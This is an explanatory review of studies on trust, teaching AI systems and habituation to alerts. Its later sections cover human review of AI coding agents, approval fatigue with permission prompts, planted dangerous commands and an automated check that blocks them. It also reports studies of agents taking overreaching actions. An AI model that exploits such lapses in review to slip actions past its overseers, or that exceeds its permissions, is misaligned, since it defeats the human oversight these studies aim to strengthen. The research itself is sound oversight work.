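An earlier pair of experiments counts against the subjectivity explanation. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues asked people to imagine sorting their boss's email into hockey and baseball with the help of a simple program. Participants reviewed 20 messages. Some saw the three words that most influenced each decision, and others didn't. Some gave no feedback, some labelled each message, and some named the three words they thought mattered.

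In one experiment with 178 people, a weak program sorted messages between two sports and got 15 of the 20 right. Honeycutt and colleagues call naming words subjective feedback, yet people who gave it rated the program as less able to tell the sports apart than people who gave no feedback did. The people who named words also trusted the program more than those who gave no feedback. Lower perceived accuracy and higher trust can therefore occur together, which neither the voice effect nor memory for errors alone predicts.

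Timing may explain why the two results differ. Smith-Renner and colleagues told people that the program would incorporate their feedback after all 20 messages, then asked whether they would trust it with their boss's email. People could think poorly of the current program and still expect the next version to be trustworthy. Participants in the face experiments had already been through the supposed updates, and many had seen the errors continue.

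### Explanations without a way to respond

Smith-Renner and colleagues also tested what happens when people can see a program's faulty reasons but can't do anything about them. With the weak program, explanations lowered trust and increased frustration, while either kind of feedback did the opposite. The two effects appeared to add up, so explanations without feedback gave people the worst experience. People wanted to be able to give feedback whether or not they had seen explanations, rating its importance at 6.4 out of 7.

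The other experiment tested 180 new people with a stronger program, which got 18 of the 20 messages right. Explanations no longer caused measurable frustration. People trusted the program less when they were asked to name important words without seeing the program's own choices than when they gave no feedback and saw no explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback if they can't see why the program needs it. The researchers recommend offering explanations together with the chance to give feedback.

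That advice is about satisfaction, and trust calibration may call for something different. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked people to explain their frustration ratings. With the weak program, 81% of those who had seen explanations said, in effect, that it was not good enough, against 26% of those who hadn't. With the strong program, 80% of those who had seen explanations thought it was good enough, against 65% of those who hadn't. (These figures seem to combine several kinds of answer, because they exceed the paper's overall counts.) Explanations lowered opinions of the weak program and raised opinions of the strong one, as good evidence should. Removing them to reduce frustration would hide useful information from users.

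The higher trust that came with feedback was partly justified. When the researchers later applied each person's feedback to the weak program, its accuracy rose from 76.5% to an average of 86.2% with chosen words and 83.6% with labels. The strong program improved by only 1.4 and 0.7 percentage points. People could not tell when their teaching would make a difference, and expected almost as much improvement from the strong program (an average rating of 5.0 out of 7) as from the weak one (5.2).

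Many participants expected the system to improve without any teaching. Of the 60 people who gave the weak program no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly classify a message it had got wrong earlier. One participant in the other experiment believed that such systems "just get better at what they do the more they do them". This belief could also help explain why people saw improvement in the textbook tasks.

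Smith-Renner and colleagues used questionnaires to measure trust, frustration and willingness to use the program. They did not measure appropriate reliance, so their results cannot show whether people who taught the program would have caught more of its mistakes.

### When lessons have no visible effect

Research on human groups suggests that asking people for input and then ignoring it lowers their trust. In their 2020 study, Honeycutt and colleagues ignored all their participants' corrections, but few participants could have known. Each new photograph showed a different scene, so a person who had removed a box from around a teapot could not check whether the system had learned about teapots. People whose corrections seemed to make the system worse did not lose measurably more trust than people who saw it improve.

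Users probably notice more easily when a system forgets something specific. In *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues had 60 people teach a mobile robot to recognise objects over five sessions each. The robot used one of three learning methods. When it forgot objects it had been taught, people's ratings of trust, competence and usability fell over the sessions, but they did not find the teaching more demanding. Because the robot actually learned and forgot, the study is stronger evidence about ignored lessons than one that simulates updates. However, it provides no direct evidence about reliance.

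A loss of trust can be appropriate. If a robot fails to recognize a cup it learned the day before, its user has reason to check its work. Losing trust is more harmful when the system does learn but gives no sign of it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which users who could not see how their feedback had changed a system became frustrated and unsure what to do next. Users may also expect large changes sooner than the learning method can produce them. If the tenant's filter needs twenty examples before it changes how it treats "deposit", she may decide after three that her corrections have no effect and stop making them. Visible signs of change, like the marks in EluciDebug, could keep her from giving up.

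Other studies of robots suggest that teaching can build trust when people can see and respond to the learner's progress. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, tested the causal effect of interactive teaching and found that it built trust and restored lost trust, even when the robot learned imperfectly. Tarakli (2026), in a doctoral thesis on teachable robots, found that people who were more involved in teaching a robot invested more of themselves in it, but that their opinion of it depended strongly on its transparency and behaviour. Both results concern how people feel about the robot, and neither shows that the teachers became better at judging when to rely on it.

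Trust also affects how people teach. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, distinguish instructing a robot (telling it what to do) from evaluating what it has done. People chose between the two according to the robot's recent performance, its overall progress and their growing trust in it. If customers who teach a product more also trust it more, the company therefore can't conclude that teaching caused the trust, since some of them may teach as they do because they already trust the product.

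### Debugging as practice in relying on AI

Only one of the experiments on teaching and correction covered here measured appropriate reliance directly. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested whether debugging an AI system, by looking for faults and fixing them, would teach people when to rely on it. They hoped that people who had found bad advice and misleading explanations themselves would judge later advice more critically.

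The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each review, they gave an answer, saw the AI's advice with the ten most influential words highlighted, and answered again. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after it, and the AI was correct on eight of the ten in each set. During the training, most participants debugged the AI on eight other reviews. They said whether its advice was right, adjusted the highlights, and then learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews as before, without feedback.

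The training did not help. Among people who debugged the AI, relative AI reliance, the rate at which they switched to its right answers, fell from 0.38 to 0.30. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, although the AI alone would have scored 80%. Relative self-reliance, the rate at which they kept their own right answers against wrong advice, went from 0.64 to 0.61, but it should have risen if they had simply become more sceptical. However, each set contained only two pieces of wrong advice, so those figures rest on at most two cases per person.

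He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people rely on it too little. AI reliance fell most, from 0.43 to 0.29, among people who met the AI's wrong advice at the start of training. But the changes did not differ significantly between the groups, including the control group. People may have relied less on the AI in the second set for some other reason, such as tiredness in a session that lasted 51 minutes on average.

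Trust hardly changed. He and colleagues found small drops on their trust scales, none of them significant.

The choice of training examples may have been part of the problem. The AI was wrong about half of the debugging reviews but only a fifth of the others. Since people never learned the right answers to the other reviews, the training was their only direct evidence of the AI's accuracy, and it made the AI look much worse than it was. Most already had a low opinion of it before the training, when they thought it had judged roughly six in ten reviews correctly, and their estimates barely changed afterwards.

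People who did badly in the first set rated the AI lowest, estimating that it had been right 4.7 times out of ten, while the best quarter estimated 6.9. This may be because someone who is often wrong will often disagree with a good adviser, and may assume that the adviser is the one who is wrong. Practice in finding the AI's errors does little to correct this, because such a person also needs to learn how often her own answers are wrong.

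A training set that matched the AI's real error rate would have a drawback too, because eight reviews would contain only one or two mistakes, too few for anyone to learn what the AI's mistakes have in common. A designer could keep the extra errors and tell people that the real rate is much lower. The experiment by He and colleagues did not test this, because they deliberately studied a situation in which users don't know the AI's accuracy.

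## Habituation defined and measured

Most of the experiments on control and teaching lasted less than an hour. People who use a system for months may handle its outputs quite differently than they did on the first day, and habituation is only one possible reason.

A habituated response weakens as a stimulus repeats and recovers at least partly when the stimulus changes or stops for a while. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* quotes a standard definition that excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles. For example, someone who moves into a flat beside a railway notices every train on the first night and hardly any a month later. Her hearing is as good as before, and she would notice at once if a train braked outside her window.

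*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes habituation as a basic form of learning that researchers have found in every organism studied, from single-celled ones to people. It saves energy for things that matter. It happens without awareness, so researchers learn little by asking people whether they have habituated. Habituation to a dialog box is a weaker response to the box itself, whereas a habit is an act that a cue sets off automatically, such as clicking "OK" whenever a box appears.

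### A nurse and an alarm

Suppose a nurse looks after a patient whose finger clip measures his blood oxygen. When the reading is low, a monitor sounds an alarm. In her first week she reaches the bed within ten seconds, but by the third month she often takes a minute or doesn't go at all. Habituation could explain this, but so could other changes that people often confuse with it.

| | What has changed | How to check |
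|---|---|---|
| Habituation | She barely notices the sound | Change the sound, or give her a week away from it |
| Trust calibration | She has learned that a loose clip causes 19 alarms in 20 | Fix the clip, let her see that the alarms are now reliable, and see whether she speeds up |
| Fatigue from workload | She hears the alarm, but she is tired and three others are sounding | Give her fewer patients or a rest |
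| Complacency in monitoring | She looks at the patient less between alarms, because she expects the monitor to catch any problem | Simulate a problem that the monitor misses |
| Loss of skill | She has become worse at judging his breathing and colour herself | Remove the monitor in a simulation and compare her with nurses who never had one |

Several of these can happen to the same nurse. Habituation and trust calibration are the hardest to separate, because a long run of harmless alarms can produce both. If the nurse glances at the pulse trace, sees the pattern of a loose clip and finishes what she is doing, she is using what she has learned, which is trust calibration. She has habituated if she is just as slow when the trace suggests a real problem, because she no longer takes in the information she needs to know when to hurry.

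A long run without harm can also be poor evidence of safety. If one alarm in 500 signals an emergency, a nurse who has heard 100 alarms has an 82% chance of never having heard one that did. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Security Under Compound Threats*, found a similar problem in interviews with 19 undocumented North Koreans in China about using phones safely. Some had become less afraid after learning more about the actual dangers, which also let them protect themselves more precisely. Others relaxed only because time had passed and nothing bad had visibly happened. Meng and colleagues call the first change adaptive habituation and the second erosive habituation. Neither involved repeated warnings, so they use "habituation" more loosely than psychologists do, but the distinction would apply equally to the nurse.

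Hospital staff often call the whole problem alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of nursing research, covers 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled a patient getting worse, and sometimes switched them off. That behaviour fits several rows of the table. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians typically reported dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, and one explained that they had opened the chart for another purpose. Better timing might help there, even if the alert looked the same.

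### Security warnings that change their appearance

Some of the clearest evidence about habituation to computer prompts comes from security warnings. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which online workers saw a dialog message repeatedly in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% recognised the change immediately.

Vance and colleagues studied how habituation develops over days. They put 15 people in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day, five days in a row, and asked them to rate the severity of the messages in pictures of software. Each person saw 20 security warnings that always looked the same and 20 whose appearance changed. Every warning appeared four times a day, and the changing ones had a different variation each time: a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers also included 20 new pictures of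 ordinary software each day to help separate habituation from fatigue, since tired people should respond less to new pictures as well as old ones.

Activity in the parts of the brain that process images fell as the warnings repeated. An eye tracker counted how often people's gaze came to rest on each picture, and the daily average fell from 9.1 times on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, the count fell by about 0.25 with each repeat of a warning, or about 0.76 over three repeats. Attention partly recovered overnight, and by the next day the count had risen by 0.37, roughly half of what was lost.

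Changing a warning's appearance slowed the loss of fixations within a day by about a third. It did not improve overnight recovery, though the researchers had expected it to. Over the week, people saw each version of a changing warning five times and each fixed warning 20 times. Part of the advantage may therefore disappear once the designer runs out of new versions.

People who look at a warning less may still behave just as safely, because they may recognise it at a glance and refuse. Vance and colleagues therefore measured behaviour in a three-week experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Every weekday, the students downloaded and ranked three apps from a store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, a warning listed what the app wanted to do. Most lists were harmless, but 37% included one of four permissions that the students had been told to refuse,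 such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time. The students had passed a quiz on these permissions and knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that asked for them.

At the start, students refused 87% of the forbidden apps whichever kind of warning they saw. After three weeks, those with fixed warnings refused 55%, and those with changing warnings refused 76%. The changing warnings came in 16 versions, rotated in sets of four.

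A single warning made almost no difference. In the study's statistical model, each additional fixed warning multiplied the odds of refusing a forbidden app by about 0.973, starting from odds of about 8 to 1. The students saw 71 warnings on average, and after that many the predicted odds were only slightly better than even (8 × 0.973⁷¹ ≈ 1.15). A test with ten warnings would have shown a drop of two or three percentage points, which is easy to overlook.

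Students were also more likely to refuse a forbidden app after a break of a day or more, as habituation predicts. But the result was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test.

Vance and colleagues discuss a rival explanation, the "crying wolf" effect, in which students learned that the warnings didn't matter because none of the forbidden apps did any harm. The researchers reply that the apps were equally harmless for students with changing warnings, who still refused them more often. That is a good reason to attribute the final 21-point difference to the appearance of the warnings, especially as both groups started at the same level. It does not explain the 11-point drop among students with changing warnings, who may also have habituated, become bored with the task or concluded that the apps were safe.

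The analysis covered only the forbidden apps. If changing warnings also made students refuse more harmless apps, that would be underreliance, and the experiment would not have detected it. The results show that changing warnings kept students cautious, but not that the warnings helped them tell dangerous apps from safe ones.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain imaging experiment in which people who had habituated to ordinary notifications responded less to security warnings. This can happen even when people know the difference. The effect was smaller when warnings looked different from notifications or required a different response. Users could therefore respond less to an agent's permission prompt because they have habituated to other boxes on the same screen, even if they have rarely seen that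 prompt.

### Too many alerts, repeated alerts and old alerts

The students saw one kind of warning about five times a day, whereas doctors see dozens of kinds. Doctors could come to respond less because there are too many warnings, because the same ones recur, or because the system is no longer new. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. Over that period, the software showed these clinicians nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug allergies and interactions.

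The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Acceptance of drug warnings was below 1% and could hardly fall further, so the reminders are more informative about habituation.

| What differed | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| Patient visits per year | No detectable difference |
| Reminders per visit | 30% lower for each additional reminder |
| Share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year | 10% lower for each additional 5 percentage points |
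| Months since a reminder was introduced | No general decline across six new reminders |

If the number of reminders causes the drop in acceptance, adding one can reduce the total number a clinician accepts. Suppose a clinician receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With four per visit she would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit.

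The study can't establish that cause because it mostly compares different clinicians, and those who get more reminders may have sicker patients or less time for each problem. One result suggests that such differences matter. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, although overload would be expected to make them accept fewer. Ancker and colleagues suspect a factor they did not measure.

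The result for repeats also has more than one possible explanation. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. Some may have stopped reading the reminder, while others may have remembered that the patient had already refused the vaccine and seen no reason to ask again. Ancker and colleagues treated repeats as probably uninformative, and did not review whether individual overrides were justified. A clinician who ignores uninformative repeats may be relying on the software appropriately.

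The six new reminders provide the most direct test of whether responses fade as a reminder gets older. Responses to only one peaked early and then dropped. It was a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, and later in the season more patients would already have had the vaccine elsewhere. Responses to two others rose slowly for about six months and then declined slowly, and responses to the remaining three had no clear pattern. Ancker and colleagues conclude that clinicians did not become desensitised over time.

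That conclusion may be too strong. More than 90 kinds of reminder were in use each year, so a new one was already a familiar sort of message when it appeared. If habituation to the older reminders had carried over to it, acceptance would have started low and had little room to fall. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial.

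### Four effects of using a system for a long time

A decline over several months can have causes unrelated to the alerts. The nurse gains experience, her patients change with the season, and the ward may lose staff. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) deal with this by comparing people with different histories at the same moment.

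Suppose a hospital gives nurses a program that recommends whether to call a doctor. Six months later, it counts how many of every 100 decisions are correct:

| The nurses' history with the program | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| They have never had it | 80 |
| They have it today for the first time | 88 |
| They have had it for every decision | 84 |
| They had it for every decision until today, when the hospital took it away | 77 |

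Wang and Baiocchi define four effects from these histories:

- Global effect = always aided − never aided = 84 − 80 = +4
- Immediate effect = aided for the first time − never aided = 88 − 80 = +8
- Habituation effect = always aided − aided for the first time = 84 − 88 = −4
- Skilling effect = aid removed after use − never aided = 77 − 80 = −3

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the result for first-time users cancels out:

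(88 − 80) + (84 − 88) = 84 − 80

A hospital that measured only the global effect would learn that the program helps, but not that half of its initial benefit has disappeared. It also wouldn't know that the nurses now do worse without the program than colleagues who never had it.

"Habituation effect" here means any change in results that comes from repeated exposure, which is much broader than habituation in psychology. The effect can be positive. If the nurses had gradually learned which patients the program misjudges, those with long experience might have made 92 correct decisions, for a habituation effect of +4. For a program that does harm at first and becomes useful with practice, Wang and Baiocchi suggest training people before they use it on real decisions.

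Comparing the beginning and end of a trial would give a different answer. Suppose that on the first day the nurses were less experienced and made 75 correct decisions alone and 85 with the program. The program's benefit has then fallen from 10 to 4. Four of those six points are the habituation effect. The other two arise because the nurses have become better on their own, so even a first-time user now gains only 8.

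A habituation effect of −4 could mean that nurses have come to overrely on the program or to underrely on it. Wang and Baiocchi use the term "yielding" for a decision in which someone would have disagreed with the program if working alone, but follows its recommendation after seeing it. Suppose first-time users yield in 20 of every 100 decisions, 14 times for the better and six for the worse, which gives the gain of 8. If nurses later overrely on the program by yielding too readily, they might yield in 30 decisions, 17 for the better and 13 for the worse, and the gain would shrink to 4. It would also shrink to 4 if they underrelied on the program because they had tired of it, and yielded in only ten decisions, seven for the better and three for the worse.

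The hospital can tell these cases apart by also recording how often nurses' decisions match the recommendation, both for nurses who see it and for nurses who don't. If seeing a recommendation never makes a nurse decide against it, the match rate for nurses who see it minus the rate for those who don't is the share of decisions in which nurses who see it yield to it. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews to find out why people behave as they do.

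### Trials that can measure the change

Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four effects with a trial in which some people always have the program, some never do, some start at different times, and some stop at different times. In week 10, for example, the hospital could compare nurses who started the program that week, those who stopped that week, those who have had it since week 1, and those who have not yet had it. The trial assigns people to these schedules at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

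Many trials instead switch the program on and off at random from one case to the next. Every nurse therefore makes both her aided and unaided decisions as someone who has used the program about half the time. If half the exposure has half the effect, the nurses in the example would make 86 correct decisions with the program and 78.5 without it. The measured benefit would be 7.5, almost twice the real global effect of 4.

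The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi model people who become steadily more likely to agree with a program the more they use it, whether or not it is right. In a long trial, the estimated benefit then differs from the true one by

−(1 − p)(2a − 1)b

Here p is the share of cases in which people see the recommendation, a is the program's accuracy, and b is how much full exposure would raise the probability of agreement. With p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the trial underestimates the benefit by 0.08, or eight correct decisions per 100. Blind agreement improves average accuracy in this model because the program is usually right. Switching case by case gives people only half the exposure, so the trial measures only part of that improvement.

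In the staggered design, fewer people contribute to each comparison, so the results vary more by chance. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of this kind of growing agreement, with b = 0.1, their design needed more than about 830 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case switching. The median trial in their review of the field had 89. A simpler design may therefore be better for a small trial meant only to estimate the global effect, but it cannot measure habituation or skilling without strong assumptions.

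The review covered randomised trials of people making repeated decisions with and without help from an algorithm, in papers published from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 51 of the 274 trials, or 19%, examined whether the effect of the help changed with repeated use or persisted after it was removed. This count is approximate because an AI tool searched and screened the papers and a single human reviewer checked the data it extracted. She changed the tool's classification on this point for 36 trials. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases, and the median participant made 28 decisions, about the number of warnings that Vance and colleagues' students saw in six days.

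### Colonoscopy after AI

A study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, has increased concern about the skilling effect. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and Baiocchi, examined how well doctors at several centres detected growths without AI after exposure to it. They reported a decline, which they described as a risk of deskilling.

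This is close to the −3 in the nurses' example, but the study was observational and lacked the comparison needed to measure the skilling effect. Measuring it requires comparing the doctors' later results with those of similar doctors who had never used AI and who examined similar patients in the same months. A comparison with the doctors' own earlier results also includes the effects of everything else that changed. Suppose the nurses made 80 correct decisions in January and 77 in June, after losing the program. If colleagues who never used it had also fallen to 77 because patients were sicker, the skilling effect would be zero. In colonoscopy, detection also depends on how many patients have growths to find, and doctors may choose which patients to examine without AI.

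Even in a well-controlled study, a drop in performance would not prove that the doctors had lost an ability. They might search less carefully because they have grown used to a marker appearing, and recover within a few days of working without it. Or they might have become worse at recognising a growth in plain view, which would probably take longer to put right. Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect measures performance at the moment the aid disappears, so it combines the two causes. Following the doctors for some weeks afterwards would help separate these causes.

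## Telling habituation from justified trust in people who review AI work

Programmers who review AI agents' code tend to approve more of it as they gain experience. This could be habituation or justified trust. If reviewers have learned that the code is usually good, it is reasonable for them to approve more and check less.

### Four hundred code reviewers

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before a project adopts them. Five coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Devin, had written the pull requests in the data, which covered about seven months of 2025 and came from public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The researchers selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, 11,429 reviews in total, and split each person's reviews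 into an earlier and a later half.

The approval rate rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. In the later half, 52% of the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often and 20% did not change. When the researchers ordered the reviews by experience and divided them into tenths, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

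A reviewer can approve a change, request corrections or just comment. Requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6% between the first and last tenths, so comment-only reviews must have made up about 61% at the start and 52% at the end. Most reviews that didn't approve the code therefore only commented on it, so the low approval rate doesn't mean that reviewers formally turned down most of the code.

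Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. The typical size of an agent's change stayed about the same. Reviewers had evidently not become more lenient towards everyone, since in the same projects approval of human programmers' code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Experience also predicted a reviewer's approvals better than the date did, which suggests that steady improvement in the agents is not the whole explanation. But experience and date are hard to separate, since a person's later reviews always have later dates.

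The study did not measure code quality, and the makers of the four main agents updated them during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that if the code improved, approving more of it would be rational. The code could also improve as the reviewer gains experience, because a reviewer who also assigns the agent's work may learn which tasks suit it and how to word them. The comparison with human code cannot exclude this, because such learning would improve only the agents' code. Teams may also have given agents more of the easy tasks and kept the hard ones for people, which would push the two approval rates apart in the way the study found.

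### Fewer comments of the same kind

Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified trust as the explanation for rising approvals, mainly because reviewers also left fewer comments. They argue that a reviewer who had only calibrated her trust would approve more changes but inspect them as deeply as before. In their data, approvals also tended to rise most among the reviewers whose comments fell most, with a correlation of −0.56.

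One benefit of knowing that a supplier is reliable is being able to check less, so a rational reviewer has no reason to keep inspecting as deeply. If the café owner has found nothing wrong with 500 deliveries from the same bakery, still counting every roll would waste her time.

The number of comments is also a poor measure of inspection. Suppose a reviewer reads every line and comments once on each fault. If the average number of faults per change drops from 1.01 to 0.79, her comments will fall by 22% and she will approve more, although she reads as much as before. The correlation between more approvals and fewer comments would also appear, since code with few faults leads to both.

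In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined whether reviewers' comments became vaguer and more repetitive with experience, as they might if reviewers were taking less care. They used the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews as the earlier study, so their finding that approvals rose does not independently confirm the earlier one, but their analysis of 10,104 comments is new. They measured the variety of the vocabulary, the unpredictability of the words, references to specific code, and whether each comment included a question or a proposed action. None of the four measures declined significantly with experience.

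Comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth of the reviews and 17.5 in the last. Together with the earlier study, this means reviewers made fewer comments, but of about the same length and kind. That would happen if they read everything and found fewer faults, or if they stopped reading after the first few files.

The later study did find one change in the language. The researchers used a program to represent the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, and found that a reviewer's later comments differed from her earlier ones more than randomly split groups of her comments differed from each other. They propose monitoring reviewers for habituation this way. But a fully attentive reviewer's comments would also change as the project moved on to new features, because she would be commenting on different code. A classifier that used these differences to tell late comments from early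 ones had an F1 score of 0.74, barely above the 0.71 it would get by labeling every comment late.

### When skipping a check makes sense

Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that an item is dangerous, c the chance that looking at it would reveal the danger, L the loss if it gets through, and k the cost of looking. Looking pays only if

p × c × L > k

Suppose a developer uses a coding agent that asks before it runs a command. She needs 30 seconds to read a command properly, and values that time at 50p.

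| Command | Chance of danger | Chance that looking reveals it | Loss if it gets through | Expected saving from looking | Cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in her first week | 1 in 500 | 80% | £1,000 | £1.60 | £0.50 |
| Ordinary, after a long good record | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | £1,000 | £0.08 | £0.50 |
| Affects the customer database, after a long good record | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | £100,000 | £8.00 | £0.50 |
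| Hard for her to understand, in her first week | 1 in 500 | 10% | £1,000 | £0.20 | £0.50 |

A reviewer should read ordinary commands in her first week. Once she has good evidence that only one in 10,000 is dangerous, she should stop, because each reading costs 50p and saves 8p on average. She should still read commands that affect the customer database, which she can recognise at a glance. If she can't understand a command, reading it isn't worth her time even in the first week, though she could ask a colleague.

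Her approval rate would show almost none of this. In the first week she would approve about 99.8% of commands if she read every one, and 100% if she read none.

She can also stop checking too soon without having habituated. If a dangerous command would cause a loss of £1,000, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than one command in 1,600 is dangerous. If her own experience is her only evidence, she needs about 4,800 harmless commands in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below that. If she stops checking after 200, she has trusted the agent too quickly, even if it later proves safe.

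The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. If checks take a developer's own time but her employer or its customers would bear the loss from a disaster, she may skip checks that they would want her to make.

The Harvard research institute D3 describes a study by Dell'Acqua that started from this incentive. He argued that people have less reason to make an effort themselves as an AI system improves, and called the result "falling asleep at the wheel". On average, recruiters who received lower-quality AI advice were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically. The formula predicts this, because those recruiters had more errors to catch.

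High approval rates for agents' actions are weak evidence of inattention. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and said that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue". Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many users click reflexively, but accepts that most of the commands are probably safe and routine. If at least 97% of them are, a careful reader would approve at least that share.

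Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything. This makes it more plausible that they pay little attention to prompts for single commands, but does not establish it. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it because she prefers a different approach, whereas a single command gives her much less to object to. To compare attention fairly, we would need to know how many of the plans and commands deserved rejection.

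### Dangerous commands planted on purpose

Researchers can get around this problem by planting wrong or dangerous items to test whether reviewers notice them. They know the right answer and can plant equally dangerous items early and late in a study, so an improvement in the agent cannot explain a fall in the share that reviewers catch. They also don't have to wait for real disasters, which may be too rare to count.

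*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes such tests for financial firms. The firm shows reviewers proposals that contain significant errors and blocks the proposed actions before they take effect. If reviewers approve proposals as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the firm's policy specifies.

We cannot tell from a missed error alone why the reviewer missed it, though. A developer who has sensibly stopped reading ordinary commands will miss a planted one that looks ordinary, just as a habituated developer would. Habituation is more likely if a developer approves a command that she could recognize as dangerous at a glance and would have refused earlier.

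Anthropic reported a test of this kind in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check let through.

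Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start or had harder tasks, and they had also had more time to get tired.

The decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. If testers had caught 17% throughout, they would have stopped 179 commands instead of 143. Habituation may have contributed to some of the other misses, since professional testers could have clicked through thousands of similar prompts before the study. But some testers may never have read prompts closely, and others may not have recognised the danger.

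The testers also had little reason to look, because their own files were not at risk. L was therefore close to zero for anyone who mainly wanted to finish the job. Developers working on their own projects might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was announcing that the automated check would replace permission prompts as the default for many customers. A good check must also let harmless commands through, but the comparison does not include how many of these the testers or the automated check stopped. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far.

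People caught a much larger share of dangerous actions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) than in Anthropic's test. Participants who approved an agent's actions one at a time allowed 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%) and refused the rest. They were supervising a simulated day of an agent's work and saw such actions repeatedly, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding to do. The share of dangers people catch seems to depend heavily on what else they are doing and how often dangers appear.

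A better test of habituation would show everyone at least 60 prompts and randomly assign each person to see the dangerous command at prompt 5 or prompt 60. Some people could also rest, or see a prompt with a new design, just before the late command. Neither change would give them new information about the agent's reliability, so if the new design helped, habituation would be a better explanation than learned trust. An improvement after a rest would be less clear evidence, because rest also relieves tiredness.

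### Checking that misses the error

People can also miss planted errors while looking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent did one task correctly, made an error in another that caused automatic checks to fail, and made a silent error in the third that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

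Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent errors in the first round and, after seeing how their solutions had performed, 51.4% in the second. Habituation should have lowered the rate. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but one participant described trust calibration, saying that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly.

In 65 of 71 attempts at tasks with a silent error, participants did some checking beyond what the study required. In 23 of those 65, the checking was only general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent's code for calculating how much a member owed ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five attempts, participants produced evidence of the error but did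 not recognise it.

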